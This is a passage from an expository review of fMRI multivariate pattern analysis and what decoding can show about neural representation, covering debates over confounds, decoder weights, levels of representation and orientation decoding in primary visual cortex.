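Head movement that tracks a film's content would not undermine prediction as long as viewers kept moving in the same way, but it confounds interpretation, however reliably it tracks the content. A statistical test would not rule it out, because the signal is real and would recur in new recordings. Head movement is therefore a third way for a decoder to succeed when the brain does not represent the feature, besides chance and traces in neural activity that the brain ignores.

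Hebart and Baker also discuss the problem, raised by Weiskopf, that a decoder can exploit a difference in noise between two conditions even when their average activity is the same. In an invented example, a voxel's activity ranges evenly from −1 to 1 in condition A and from −4 to 4 in condition B, so the average is zero in both. A decoder that labels every value above 1.5 as B and all others as A will get all the A trials and 31% of the B trials right, for an accuracy of 66%.

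The experimental design alone can produce such a difference in spread. fMRI responses last for several seconds, so the responses to successive events overlap, and researchers have to estimate each one from the mixture. If a button press usually follows condition B but not condition A, the estimates for B will vary more. A decoder could then tell the conditions apart even if the brain responded to them identically. If the difference in spread instead comes from the neurons, another brain region could in principle use it, but the decoder's accuracy is the same in either case.

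Decoding accuracy also does not measure how important a feature is to a region, because researchers can raise it by averaging several trials before they train the decoder.

Hebart and Baker keep the word "information" but define it narrowly, as a statistical dependence that machine learning can detect and that researchers believe to be neural. They state that information in this sense does not imply that the region can pass it on or that behaviour depends on it. Under this definition, researchers can correctly claim to have decoded information from a region without settling whether the region represents it. Hebart and Baker suggest that in many cases researchers should consider replacing decoders with multivariate encoding methods, whose assumptions are easier to see.

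### Defending linear readout

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen make a stronger claim for decoding. They defend linear decoders by arguing that a single neuron could plausibly compute the same kind of weighted sum, which is also the argument behind the dictum's fourth premise. They note that researchers who then call a linearly decodable population an explicit representation do so "with the tacit assumption that downstream neurons actually do use the information". They recommend testing that assumption by manipulating the activity and observing behaviour.

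The layers of the onion in their title represent how much a method of analysis discards. The outermost layer contains everything about the recorded activity, including where each neuron is. The next layer is the set of response profiles, which describe how each neuron responds to each stimulus. The representational geometry is deeper, and keeps the distances between the patterns but not how individual neurons contribute to them. Single linear decoders are at the centre, and each measures the geometry along one direction.

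The peeling can remove facts that a real neuron's readout depends on. Suppose there are 100 neurons, each with the same amount of independent noise (a standard deviation of 1), and two stimuli. In a concentrated code, one neuron's average response differs by 2 between the stimuli and the other 99 neurons do not distinguish them. In a spread-out code, the average response of every neuron differs by 0.2. The distance between the two patterns is the same, because √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. A decoder that receives all 100 neurons can therefore do equally well with either code. A neuron with fewer inputs can't:

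| Inputs to the downstream neuron | Best accuracy, concentrated code | Best accuracy, spread-out code |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 neurons | 84% | 84% |
| 10 neurons | 84% if they include the informative one, otherwise 50% | 62% |
| 1 neuron | 84% if it is the informative one, otherwise 50% | 54% |

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen accept the point. They write that no single neuron is likely to receive input from all of V1, so a decoder that reads the whole area may be biologically implausible. They also imagine someone secretly replacing a set of V1 recordings with a mathematically rotated version, in which every response is a mixture of all the original ones. A physiologist might not recognise the new data as coming from V1, because the neurons would no longer respond only to small parts of the visual field. Yet linear decoding and RSA would give exactly the same results as before.

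They therefore consider narrower definitions of explicit information. Under one, information is explicit only if a linear decoder can read it from a limited number of neurons. Another requires that the decoder can read it from neurons close to one another, because long connections take up space and use energy, and most connections in the brain are local. The narrowest requires that a single neuron carry the information, which was a common definition before researchers routinely recorded many neurons at once. Applying any of these definitions requires going back to the outer layers of the onion, since neither a decoding score from the whole population nor its geometry shows how the information is distributed across neurons.

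These refinements bring the defence close to the criticism. Ritchie and colleagues objected that a decoder may use information that the brain does not. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen reply, in effect, that researchers can choose decoders that resemble real neurons more closely. Such decoders would give better evidence of what a downstream neuron could read, but they would not show that any neuron reads it. Most decoding studies also do not restrict their decoders in this way, and the usual decoder can give a weight to every voxel or neuron in the region.

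### Changing the question

Baker and colleagues respond to the dispute by asking what researchers want to use the word "representation" for. The seven authors come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They identify four aspects that different definitions emphasise, without trying to agree on one definition.

Three of them match the distinction between carried, usable and used information. The fourth is whether the information is useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may not help it find a way through, but may help it find a place to climb out.

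A state can have some of these aspects without the others. Useful information may be in an unusable format, as object identity is in the retina. Wall texture may be linearly decodable, and so usable, but irrelevant to what the rat is trying to do. A state can also be useful and usable without having any effect.

From the four aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels of thinking about representation:

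| Level | What counts as a representation | Typical evidence | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: information | A state that depends statistically on something | A correlation between activity and a stimulus | Which of many correlated things the state represents |
| 2: usable | A state with information that is relevant to a goal, in a format that a later stage could read, or both | Linear decoding, RSA | Whether anything reads it |
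| 3: used | A state that affects later processing or behaviour | Changing the state and observing the effects | The exact format and content |

Level 1 is very permissive, and even a person's heart rate represents their excitement at this level. Some neurons in V1 respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and at Level 1 such a neuron represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of visual texture, all at once. Level 1 also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. People often see faces in electrical sockets, but if a face-selective region responded to sockets exactly as it does to faces, at Level 1 it would correctly represent "a face or a socket".

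Level 2 allows for mistakes because it brings in goals. If the region's task is to find other people, its response to the socket is a misrepresentation. Level 2 also explains what the early stages of vision achieve. They make information more usable without adding any. Baker and colleagues place linear decoding at this level because the researcher who trains the decoder makes assumptions about which information matters and which formats the brain can read. RSA, which they also place here, tests whether two systems hold similar information in a similar format, but not what either system does with it.

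The conclusions of a Level 2 study depend on these assumptions. Baker and colleagues say that such studies give "how possibly" explanations, which describe one way the system might work. For a "how actually" explanation, researchers need Level 3 evidence that the state makes a difference. Level 3 evidence also reveals a kind of error that the other levels miss. For example, someone who puts on prism glasses that shift the visual scene will at first reach to the side of an object. Their visual system still has the information needed to locate the object, but the brain misuses it.

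Level 3 has difficulties too. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the frog's attempt to catch prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving object". A stroke could also change how a frog hunts, but not because of any content. Level 3 also excludes information that a system has stored but can't yet act on. For example, someone may memorise a foreign phrase by its sound and only later learn enough of the language to act on it. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues refuse to rank the levels and say that each suits different research.

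Whether something is useful or usable also depends on the user, which may be the whole animal, one part of its brain or someone outside it. An engineer could use a person's brainwaves as a password, for example, without caring what they represent to the brain. Brain–computer interfaces are a less clear case. In principle they need only decodable signals, but experiments with macaques suggest that the animals can control them mainly with well-established patterns of activity. Baker and colleagues think the brain probably already uses these patterns.

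Under this scheme, the dictum means something different at each level. At Level 1, decoding a feature from brain activity is enough to show representation if the result is not spurious, so the dictum is true but uninteresting. At Level 2, successful linear decoding is almost the definition of representation, and the debate is about whether the information is relevant and the decoder appropriate. The dictum is a substantial claim about evidence only at Level 3. Ritchie and colleagues require a representation to play its role because of the information it carries, which puts them at Level 3. A researcher who says that a region represents faces in the Level 2 sense need not disagree with them.

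Baker and colleagues call it a "reasonable assumption" that the brain probably uses information that is present, relevant and easy to decode, though they cite Ritchie and colleagues' warning that this is not always justified. The assumption is close to the decoder's dictum. Sorting definitions into levels leaves part of the dispute unresolved, because it doesn't show how often the assumption holds.

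At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some said they think at a higher level than they publish, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was informal and the sample small, but it suggests that some researchers who publish evidence of usable information are really interested in what the brain uses.

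In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues also divide representation into several dimensions. But they argue that the brain can approximate codes of any complexity, and this makes Level 2 hard to separate from Level 1. If a "later stage" can include everything that follows, the retina's information about objects is already in a usable format, since people recognise objects from it. Baker and colleagues accept that, in this sense, a person's retina represents objects for that person. To keep the levels separate, a researcher has to specify which later stage reads the information and how much processing it may perform.

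### Voxels, neurons and what the brain could use

The remaining disagreement is about Level 2. Ritchie and colleagues say that decoding does not even show that the brain could use the information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen say that a downstream neuron could use any linearly decodable information if it receives input from the entire code.

Part of this dispute is about what it means to say that the brain "could" use some information. In a weak sense, it could if a neuron with suitable connections would be able to extract the information. When researchers have recorded from individual neurons, successful linear decoding is nearly enough to establish this, because the decoder's weights describe the connections that such a neuron would need. In a stronger sense, the brain could use the information only if some neuron has those connections or could acquire them, which decoding does not establish.

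The gap between the two senses depends partly on how many neurons the decoder needs. If it needs thousands from across a region, there may be no downstream neuron that receives input from all of them. If almost any hundred neighbouring neurons are enough, many downstream neurons probably receive sufficient input. A decoder that succeeds with fewer neurons can therefore be better evidence that the brain can use the information than a more accurate decoder that needs the whole population.

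With fMRI, the decoder's weights apply to voxels, and no neuron has voxels as inputs. The defenders can partly answer this objection. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe fMRI measurements as similar to averages of activity over small regions of space and time. If a voxel's signal were exactly the average activity of its neurons, a weighted sum of voxels would also be a weighted sum of neurons. Suppose one voxel averages neurons a and b, another averages c and d, and the decoder subtracts the second voxel from the first. It computes (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2, which gives a and b weights of +0.5 and c and d weights of −0.5. Anything linearly decodable from such voxels would therefore be linearly decodable from the neurons.

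Real voxels do not meet the assumption. Their signals depend on blood oxygen, and head movement, breathing and heartbeat also affect them. A decoder can therefore succeed by using a difference that is not in the neurons. Even when the difference is neural, a downstream neuron is unlikely to apply the decoder's weights. It would need input from nearly every neuron in every voxel the decoder uses, and it might have to add up that input over seconds, although people recognise objects much faster than that.

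Voxels can also mislead by hiding differences between neurons that a downstream neuron could still respond to, just as a regional average can hide differences between voxels. Baker and colleagues add that the relevant activity may be too brief for fMRI to detect.

The defenders are therefore more convincing about data from neurons, and the critics about data from voxels. Better knowledge of the brain's wiring would help settle what information the brain could use in the stronger sense. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen suggest that researchers could define directly accessible information by the actual connections between neurons instead of by how close together the neurons are.

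## Thought experiments and simulations in which the answer is known

For most brain regions, researchers have no independent record of what the activity represents against which to check a decoding result. Philosophers and methodologists have therefore constructed cases in which they know where the decoder's information comes from. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard (2021), in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, use such cases to raise four problems for MVPA. Two of them, cross-cut categories and misrepresentation, concern a strong sense of representation, in which a state's content helps to explain behaviour. The other two, orthogonalisation and null results, arise even in a weak sense, in which a state only has to vary reliably with what it represents.

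### Categories that coincide

Suppose a neuroscientist scans people while they look at pictures of living and non-living things. A decoder can distinguish the two kinds using activity in some region, and she concludes that she has found the patterns that represent them. She dies before publishing, and her notes are lost. A successor finds the scans and pictures, and notices that the pictures show either small or large things. By coincidence, all the small things are living and all the large things are not. The successor trains a decoder to distinguish small from large, it succeeds, and she concludes that the patterns represent size.

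The successor's decoder was bound to succeed. Every scan that was labeled "living" is now labeled "small", so the training procedure receives the same numbers in the same two groups.

Gessell and colleagues compare the decoder to a linguist in a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", then says it in front of white things, food and jumping animals to see whether the speaker agrees. This rules out some other meanings, but not "undetached rabbit parts", because these are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine concluded that the speaker's behaviour could never settle what the word refers to. Gessell and colleagues think that a decoder's translation of brain activity into categories is just as tentative.

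Gessell and colleagues argue that something similar may have happened in real research. Haxby and colleagues identified bottles, among other things, from patterns in the ventral temporal cortex. Konkle and Oliva (2012) later found that patterns in this part of the brain depend on whether the object in a picture is larger or smaller than a person in real life, even when all the pictures are the same size. Konkle and Caramazza (2013) found that animacy matters too. Gessell and colleagues ask how anyone could know that the pattern Haxby and colleagues used to identify bottles represented "bottle" and not "bottle smaller than me". Size and animacy can't fully explain the result, because bottles, scissors and shoes are all small and inanimate, and the patterns must have distinguished between them to some extent for 96% of all comparisons to be correct. But bottles also differ from scissors and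 shoes in shape, so the pattern might have represented shape instead.

Letting an algorithm find the important features, instead of choosing categories in advance, may not avoid the problem. Goddard and colleagues (2018), whose work Gessell and colleagues discuss, tried several such algorithms on data with a known structure of only two or three dimensions. The algorithms found different features, and some of their solutions looked nothing like the true structure.

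### Testing on items that separate the categories

To narrow down which features a decoder of cats and dogs depends on, Kriegeskorte and Douglas propose making artificial stimuli that have only some of the animals' distinctive features. If a decoder trained on natural photographs still works on these stimuli, the region probably responds to some of the features that remain.

The same approach would distinguish activity that tracks life from activity that tracks size. The researchers would train the decoder on small living things, such as mice, and large non-living things, such as lorries, then test it on elephants and keys. If the activity tracks size, the pattern for an elephant will resemble the pattern for a lorry, and the pattern for a key will resemble the pattern for a mouse. The decoder will then label the elephant "non-living" and the key "living", so its accuracy will fall below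 chance.

Suppose that the decoder's weighted sum averages +1 for small living things and −1 for large non-living things, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The decoder labels every positive sum "living" and is right 84% of the time on the kinds of item it was trained on. Its accuracy on the new items depends on how much of the sum comes from each property:

| What the activity depends on | Accuracy on mice and lorries | Average sum for an elephant | Accuracy on elephants and keys |
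|---|---|---|---|
| Only life | 84% | +1 | 84% |
| Three-quarters life, one-quarter size | 84% | +0.5 | 69% |
| Life and size equally | 84% | 0 | 50% |
| Only size | 84% | −1 | 16% |

The original test can't distinguish these four regions, but the new one can. An accuracy of 16% is as informative as 84%, because a decoder that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%.

A score of 50% is harder to interpret. The region might respond to elephants and keys in a way that has little to do with its responses to mice and lorries. Or one voxel might track life while another tracks size. A decoder trained on mice and lorries would use both voxels, and their signals would cancel out for elephants and keys. In that case, the researchers could retrain the decoder on all four kinds of item and decode each property separately.

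Gessell and colleagues accept that this is probably the best response in practice. But they point out that anyone who gives it accepts their point that neither neuroscientist should have claimed to know what the patterns in the original experiments represented. They add that a new experiment may contain another unnoticed coincidence. For example, the living things in the new pictures might all have curved outlines.

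This problem is more serious for some categories than for others. Once someone suggests that activity might represent curved outlines rather than life, researchers can design an experiment that separates the two, and each such experiment leaves fewer alternatives. But some categories always coincide. Gessell and colleagues mention another of Quine's examples, animals with hearts and animals with kidneys, which are the same animals. No set of photographs of real animals could separate these categories, and neither could an experiment that measured people's behaviour towards the animals, so this indeterminacy is not specific to decoding.

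Gessell and colleagues likewise say that their challenges probably apply to almost any neuroimaging method, and that they single out MVPA because its advocates have claimed more for it. They expect progress to require both interventions on the brain and better theories, since the same recordings can be interpreted differently under different theories. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings are usually taken to show that neurons in the visual cortex represent the orientation of a line, but in a theory called predictive coding, the same neurons represent the mismatch between what the brain expected and the signal from the eye.

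They say they aim to show that MVPA alone gives no "conclusive evidence" of representation, but the decoder's dictum doesn't claim that the evidence is conclusive. The living/small example counts against the dictum, but mainly because the original experiment had not ruled out an obvious alternative.

### What a decoder's mistakes show

Representations can be wrong, as when someone sees a face in an electrical socket. Gessell and colleagues argue that a method for finding out what a pattern represents should be able to identify such errors, and that decoding can't.

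Their example continues the story of the two neuroscientists. The original decoder labels a cow "non-living", and the neuroscientist who trained it concludes that the brain misrepresented the cow as non-living. Her successor's decoder labels the front of a building "small", and he or she concludes that the brain misrepresented the building's size. But this building happens to look like a living thing, so the brain may instead have misrepresented whether it is alive. Similarly, the brain may have misrepresented the cow's size. Gessell and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer either neuroscientist's account.

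The cow is more informative than they allow. It is large and living, so it separates the two categories, as the elephants in the table do. If the pattern tracks size, the brain's response to the cow isn't an error. Noise could have produced the cow's label, but if the decoder regularly labelled large animals "non-living", this would support the size hypothesis. The building is neither living nor small. If similar buildings regularly received the same label as this one, the region might be responding to the appearance of life.

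A decoder can also make a mistake when the brain does not, for example if a noisy scan leads it to mislabel a cow that the volunteer recognises. A reviewer suggested to Gessell and colleagues that researchers could study trials on which the volunteer answers wrongly. If the volunteer reports a dog when the picture shows a cat, researchers can check whether the activity looks more like the usual pattern for dogs. Gessell and colleagues doubt that this would work widely, because a wrong answer may only mean that the volunteer was tired or pressed the wrong button, and because the method has so far required tasks with very few possible answers. They admit that their reply is not decisive.

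The problem of orthogonalisation arises when researchers apply a decoder to a new kind of item. When a decoder is trained to tell cats from dogs, the features they share, such as being alive and furry, don't help it. If it relies only on dogs being friendly and cats being aloof, it will label a friendly teddy bear "dog" with high confidence. It will have low confidence about a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, even though rabbits are much more like dogs than teddy bears are. It will also have low confidence about a teddy bear that is equally friendly and aloof. Low confidence can therefore mean that an item resembles both categories or that it resembles neither.

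This matters in memory research. Suppose a volunteer tries to recall which of two pictures went with a word, and a decoder scores each picture by how closely the activity resembles its pattern. Many decoders turn such scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The scores might be 5 and 5 if the volunteer recalls both pictures, or 0 and 0 if the volunteer recalls neither. Either way, the decoder gives each picture a probability of 50%.

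Some researchers add a neutral category to the training data. If the neutral category has a score of 2.5, the decoder assigns 48% to each picture's category and 4% to the neutral one for someone who recalls both pictures. For someone who recalls neither, it assigns 7% to each picture's category and 86% to the neutral one. Gessell and colleagues object that nobody knows which features the decoder uses to recognise the neutral category. That is true, but it raises the problem of coinciding categories again. Researchers can still use the neutral category to distinguish confusion from forgetting.

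### Predicting a code from the wrong features

One simulation used the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli, with a code that was known exactly. The 17 binary digits of each number stood in for activity in 17 voxels, and its five decimal digits were the features of an encoding model. A linear regression learned from 90% of the numbers to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones. The test then ranked the remaining 10,000 numbers by how closely their binary digits matched each prediction. On average, the correct number ranked above about 70% of the others, compared with 50% by chance.

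A researcher who treated successful prediction as evidence of the code would wrongly conclude that the voxels encode decimal digits. The model could succeed because the first decimal digit is a good guide to the first binary digit. That binary digit stands for 65,536, so it is 1 for every number from 70,000 upwards and 0 for every number below 60,000. But a weighted sum of the decimal digits hardly predicts the last binary digit, which depends on whether the number is odd.

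The wrong features in this simulation do worse than the right ones would, unlike in the feature fallacy described earlier, where two sets of features made identical predictions. When the code differed from decimal notation only in using a letter for each digit, the same method decoded the numbers perfectly. This supports Kriegeskorte and Douglas's advice to compare several models. The simulation had no noise, so any shortfall in accuracy had to come from the model. With real scans, researchers first have to estimate how much of the shortfall is due to noise.

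Decoding can also make a code look more complicated than it is. MVPA can find a difference between conditions that a test of each voxel separately misses, even if the region does not represent that difference in a pattern with several dimensions. This happened in the simulation by Davis and colleagues mentioned earlier, where the regions responded to only one variable.

Suppose that a region responds only to brightness, and that a bright picture changes the activity of two voxels in three people as follows, compared with a dim one:

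| Person | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| C | −1 | −3 | +2 |

Neither voxel responds consistently across the group, so a test of each voxel finds nothing reliable. The difference between the voxels is the same in everyone, and many forms of MVPA would detect it because they remove each person's overall level of response. Yet brightness is the only thing that affects either voxel. *fMRI: Can MVPA Really Help Crack The Neural Code?*, by the science blogger Neuroskeptic, quotes Davis and colleagues' conclusion that MVPA may show only "that the effect of an experimental variable varies across voxels". Researchers already assume this in most fMRI studies. Davis and colleagues recommend building and testing explicit models of possible codes to learn more about the code.

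### What the weights show

Researchers often want to know where in the brain the decoded information is, but the decoder's weights can be a misleading guide. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with two voxels. Let the signal be +1 when a volunteer sees a cat and −1 when they see a dog. Voxel 1 has the signal plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Voxel 2 has exactly the same noise and no signal.

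Suppose that the volunteer sees a cat and the noise happens to be −3. The activity is then −2 in voxel 1 and −3 in voxel 2. A decoder that had only voxel 1 would label the trial "dog", because the activity is negative. A decoder that subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1 gets −2 − (−3) = +1, which is the signal. Over many trials, the accuracies are:

| What the decoder uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 69% |
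| Voxel 2 | 50% |
| Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 | 100% |

The best decoder has weights of +1 and −1, so a brain map of the sizes of the weights would mark the two voxels as equally important. In one sense they are, because the decoder's accuracy falls from 100% to 69% without voxel 2. But the activity in voxel 2 has nothing to do with cats or dogs. This can happen even if the noise in the two voxels is not identical. If voxel 2 also had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best weights would be +1 and −0.8, and the accuracy would be 87%.

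The brain could perform the same subtraction if the noise comes from the neurons, because a later neuron with input from both places could cancel it. Noise from head movement in the scanner is not in the neurons' own signals, so the brain would have nothing to subtract.

Like the redundant regions that Weiskopf describes, a voxel with useful information can get a weight of zero if another voxel has the same signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore recommend interpreting a decoder's accuracy within a chosen region rather than the individual weights.

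In *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis*, Anderson and Oates (2010) used simulations to test how stable a decoder's weights are. Their artificial scans had 25 voxels, each either active or inactive, and came from two conditions. Each condition had a common pattern and a rarer one, in a ratio of 4 to 1, and every voxel had a 5% chance of being in the wrong state. They made 20 datasets of 80 scans. For each dataset, they trained a linear decoder on 40 scans and tested it on the other 40. The average accuracy was about 80%.

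They then listed the ten voxels with the highest weights in each dataset. Every voxel appeared on at least two of the 20 lists, and none appeared on more than 12. Random lists would have included each voxel eight times on average, so the results were not far from chance. Training and testing on different divisions of the same data didn't solve the problem. Over ten rounds, 23 of the 25 voxels were among the top ten at least once. Anderson and Oates explain that the training examples are noisy and that the decoder needs only some of the useful voxels to succeed.

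They also made the two patterns in each condition equally common. Each voxel was then active half the time in both conditions, so only the relationships between voxels distinguished the conditions. A linear decoder can't use this information. A decoder that could use the products of pairs of voxels was right every time, but the products that mattered most to it varied between datasets. Scans of 100 voxels gave 5,050 products, including each voxel multiplied by itself. On average, two datasets shared only 101 of their 500 most important products, compared with about 50 if the products were selected at random.

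Two decoders can use different information from the same data. Anderson and Oates made patterns of 20 values, each +1 or −1, that differed between conditions in two ways. In one condition, the last two values always differed from each other and the first five added up to less than zero. In the other, the last two were always the same and the first five added up to more than zero. A linear decoder gave large weights to the first five values and almost none to the rest. A decoder that used products of values relied almost entirely on the product of the last two. If the two groups of values came from different brain regions, the choice of decoder would determine which region appeared important.

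Anderson and Oates give a related thought experiment, based on a study in which Haynes and Rees (2005) decoded the orientation of lines from V1 even when the lines appeared too briefly for people to perceive them consciously. Suppose that a tone had indicated each line's orientation to the volunteers. They could then have reported the orientation correctly, in agreement with the decoder, but they would have been relying on the tone, while the decoder would probably still have relied on V1.

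### Confounds that differ between people

Averaging over people in a standard fMRI analysis may cancel out an irrelevant difference between conditions. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that MVPA can preserve it. Neuroskeptic's post *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?* illustrates this with volunteers who imagine apples and bananas. Some find apples harder to imagine and others find bananas harder, and many brain areas become more active when people concentrate.

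Suppose that activity in such an area is one unit higher for apples in half the volunteers and one unit higher for bananas in the other half. These opposite effects cancel, so the average difference is zero. But researchers usually train a separate decoder for each person, and each decoder learns which fruit goes with higher activity in that person's brain. If every decoder is right 70% of the time, the average accuracy is also 70%, because accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. The area therefore appears to represent fruit when it only tracks effort.

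Todd and colleagues found evidence of this in real data from people who followed two different rules. The rules were equally difficult on average, and MVPA found several areas whose activity patterns depended on which rule a person was following. The effect disappeared when the analysis controlled for each person's reaction times, which indicate how difficult they found each rule. Todd and colleagues object only to concluding that such an area represents the rule, not to using its activity for prediction.

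The result does not show that reaction times explain most decoding of rules. In *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, Woolgar, Golland and Bode found that reaction times made a negligible difference in their data. Controlling for reaction time can also remove a real effect, since people may respond more slowly to a rule because of the way the brain represents it.

Removing a confound can cause further errors. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two common methods on simulated data and brain scans. In the scans, they tried to decode people's gender while controlling for brain size. One method discarded people until brain size no longer differed between the groups. This made accuracy too high because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. The other method estimated the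 effect of brain size from the whole dataset and subtracted it before training. This made accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. That bias disappeared when they estimated and subtracted the effect separately within each round of training and testing. In the living/small experiment, below-chance accuracy would be good evidence that the region tracked size, but only if the researchers had first ruled out this kind of error.

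### When decoding fails

Ritchie and colleagues warn against treating poor decoding as a sign that a region does not represent something. Gessell and colleagues develop this warning in their problem of null results. Decoding may fail because of the choice of stimuli. For example, a region might distinguish living from non-living things only when they move, so film clips would reveal a difference that photographs did not. Decoding may also fail because the decoder is unsuitable, as the linear decoder was when Anderson and Oates made the two patterns in each condition equally common.

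The measurements may also be too coarse. A typical voxel three millimetres across contains about 630,000 neurons. If half respond more strongly to living things and half respond more strongly to non-living things, by the same amount, the voxel's average activity will be the same for both. Even a perfect decoder would then fail to distinguish the two categories, although the neurons do.

A failure to decode is evidence against representation only to the extent that the decoder would have succeeded if the region had represented the category. To estimate how likely the decoder would have been to succeed, researchers need regions where they already know from other evidence what the neurons represent, such as the regions in monkeys where fMRI decoding failed to detect face identity.

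## Decoding in brain areas whose code is already known

Recordings from single neurons show what neurons in a few parts of the visual system respond to, so researchers can check fMRI decoding against those recordings. Decoders read the orientation of lines well from V1, but they probably use a different signal from the one researchers first proposed. They read the direction of motion better from V1 than from an area that specialises in motion. They fail to read the identity of faces from areas of the monkey brain where neurons clearly distinguish it.

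### Orientation in primary visual cortex

Many neurons in V1 respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle. Neurons that respond most to the same angle sit together in columns, and this angle changes slightly from one column to the next. In humans, the columns cover the full range of angles within about two millimetres of cortex. A typical fMRI voxel is two or three millimetres wide, so it should contain roughly equal numbers of neurons for each angle, and its average activity should hardly change when a grating rotates.

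Yet Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, could tell which of eight gratings, oriented 22.5 degrees apart, a person was looking at. Their decoder used 400 voxels from V1 and neighbouring V2. Its root mean squared error ranged from 18 to 31 degrees across four volunteers, compared with 53 degrees for guessing, and when it was wrong, it mostly chose a neighbouring angle. Haynes and Rees also decoded orientation from V1 that year.

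Kamitani and Tong suggested that the columns are slightly irregular, so each voxel contains a few more neurons for some angles than for others. Unevenly spaced blood vessels could have the same effect. The bias in any one voxel would be tiny, but a decoder can combine hundreds of voxels. Suppose the responses to two gratings differ in each voxel by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, and the noise is independent across voxels. A decoder would then be right 54% of the time with one voxel, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. When Kamitani and Tong simulated a row of perfectly regular columns, decoding was poor. Slightly irregular columns gave results much like those from the real scans.

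The simulation showed that irregular columns could be enough for decoding, but not that the decoder was using them. If it was, fMRI could detect structures smaller than its voxels, and researchers might hope to study fine-grained codes elsewhere in the brain in the same way.

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, found a much larger pattern. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring places. Voxels tended to respond most strongly to stripes that pointed towards the centre of gaze, which are vertical for places above or below the centre and horizontal for places to its left or right. This radial bias changes smoothly across V1, so it appears even in large voxels.

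To test whether decoding depended on the bias, Freeman and colleagues trained a decoder to choose among 16 angles. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. They then used separate scans to find which part of the visual field each voxel responded to, and removed the orientation preference that this location predicted. Accuracy fell to 20%, about what they expected given their imperfect measurements of these locations. When they removed randomly assigned preferences instead, accuracy fell only to 43%. They also grouped voxels by the direction from the centre of gaze that they responded to, and averaged each group. Accuracy stayed well above chance even with very few groups, but it fell to chance when they averaged voxels into a small enough number of random groups.

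Kamitani and Tong had already checked for a radial bias, and it had seemed to matter little. When they divided the voxels into 16 sectors of the visual field and equalised the average activity of each sector, the decoder's error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees. But this method leaves part of the bias in place if it is stronger in some voxels of a sector than in others. If radial stripes raise one voxel's activity by 1 and another's in the same sector by 3, the second voxel will still be more active than the first after the correction, and a decoder can use the difference.

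The two groups also drew different conclusions from the same observation. In two of Kamitani and Tong's volunteers, a decoder trained on one day worked almost as well on scans made 31 or 40 days later. Kamitani and Tong took this as a sign that the signal was physiologically stable. Freeman and colleagues thought it made the columns an unlikely source of the signal, because small biases from irregular columns would not be consistent between sessions, whereas a large map would be.

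Swisher and colleagues (2010) had tried to settle the matter by filtering the scans. Decoding got worse when they blurred away fine detail but still worked when they removed coarse patterns, so they concluded that the useful signal was fine-grained. Freeman and colleagues applied the same filters while decoding where in the visual field a stimulus appeared, which nobody thinks depends on irregular columns, and got nearly identical results. Even a large map contains fine detail, because it reverses abruptly at the border of V1 and the folds of the cortex distort it. The filters therefore can't show whether the signal comes from irregular columns or from a large map.

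In 2014 Carlson proposed that the edges of the stimulus might explain why orientation can be decoded from V1. Experimenters usually show a grating through a disc- or ring-shaped window. The stripes meet the edge of the window at different angles in different places, which affects how strongly V1 responds there. When the grating rotates, the places with the strongest response move around the edge. A decoder could then identify the orientation from where activity was highest, even if every voxel contained an equal mix of neurons preferring different orientations.

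Wardle and colleagues (2017), in *Edge-Related Activity Is Not Necessary to Explain Orientation Decoding*, tested this by mapping which part of the visual field each voxel responded to. Carlson's own group ran the study and concluded that decoding probably does not need activity from the edges. But Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, found that the window's effect can completely determine the orientation preferences that fMRI measures. Heeger and Merriam had also worked on the 2011 study, in which a grating that faded out gradually over five degrees of the visual field still produced a radial map, although a weaker one.

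Other experiments used spirals to try to rule out the radial bias. The lines of a logarithmic spiral keep a constant angle to the radius. A spiral at +45 degrees and its mirror image at −45 degrees are equally far from radial everywhere, so a decoder can't use a purely radial bias to distinguish them. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, decoded such spirals. They also decoded stimuli made by swapping patches between the two members of a pair, so that neither had a coherent overall pattern. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* also used spirals to argue that fMRI is sensitive to fine-grained information.

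But spirals do not rule out every large-scale bias. The lines of one spiral are vertical along one diagonal of the visual field, and those of its mirror image are vertical along the other. If V1 responds more strongly to vertical lines, a decoder could use the coarse pattern of activity to tell the spirals apart. Decoding of the patchwork stimuli is harder to explain this way, but these stimuli have many internal edges, which might have effects like those of the window.

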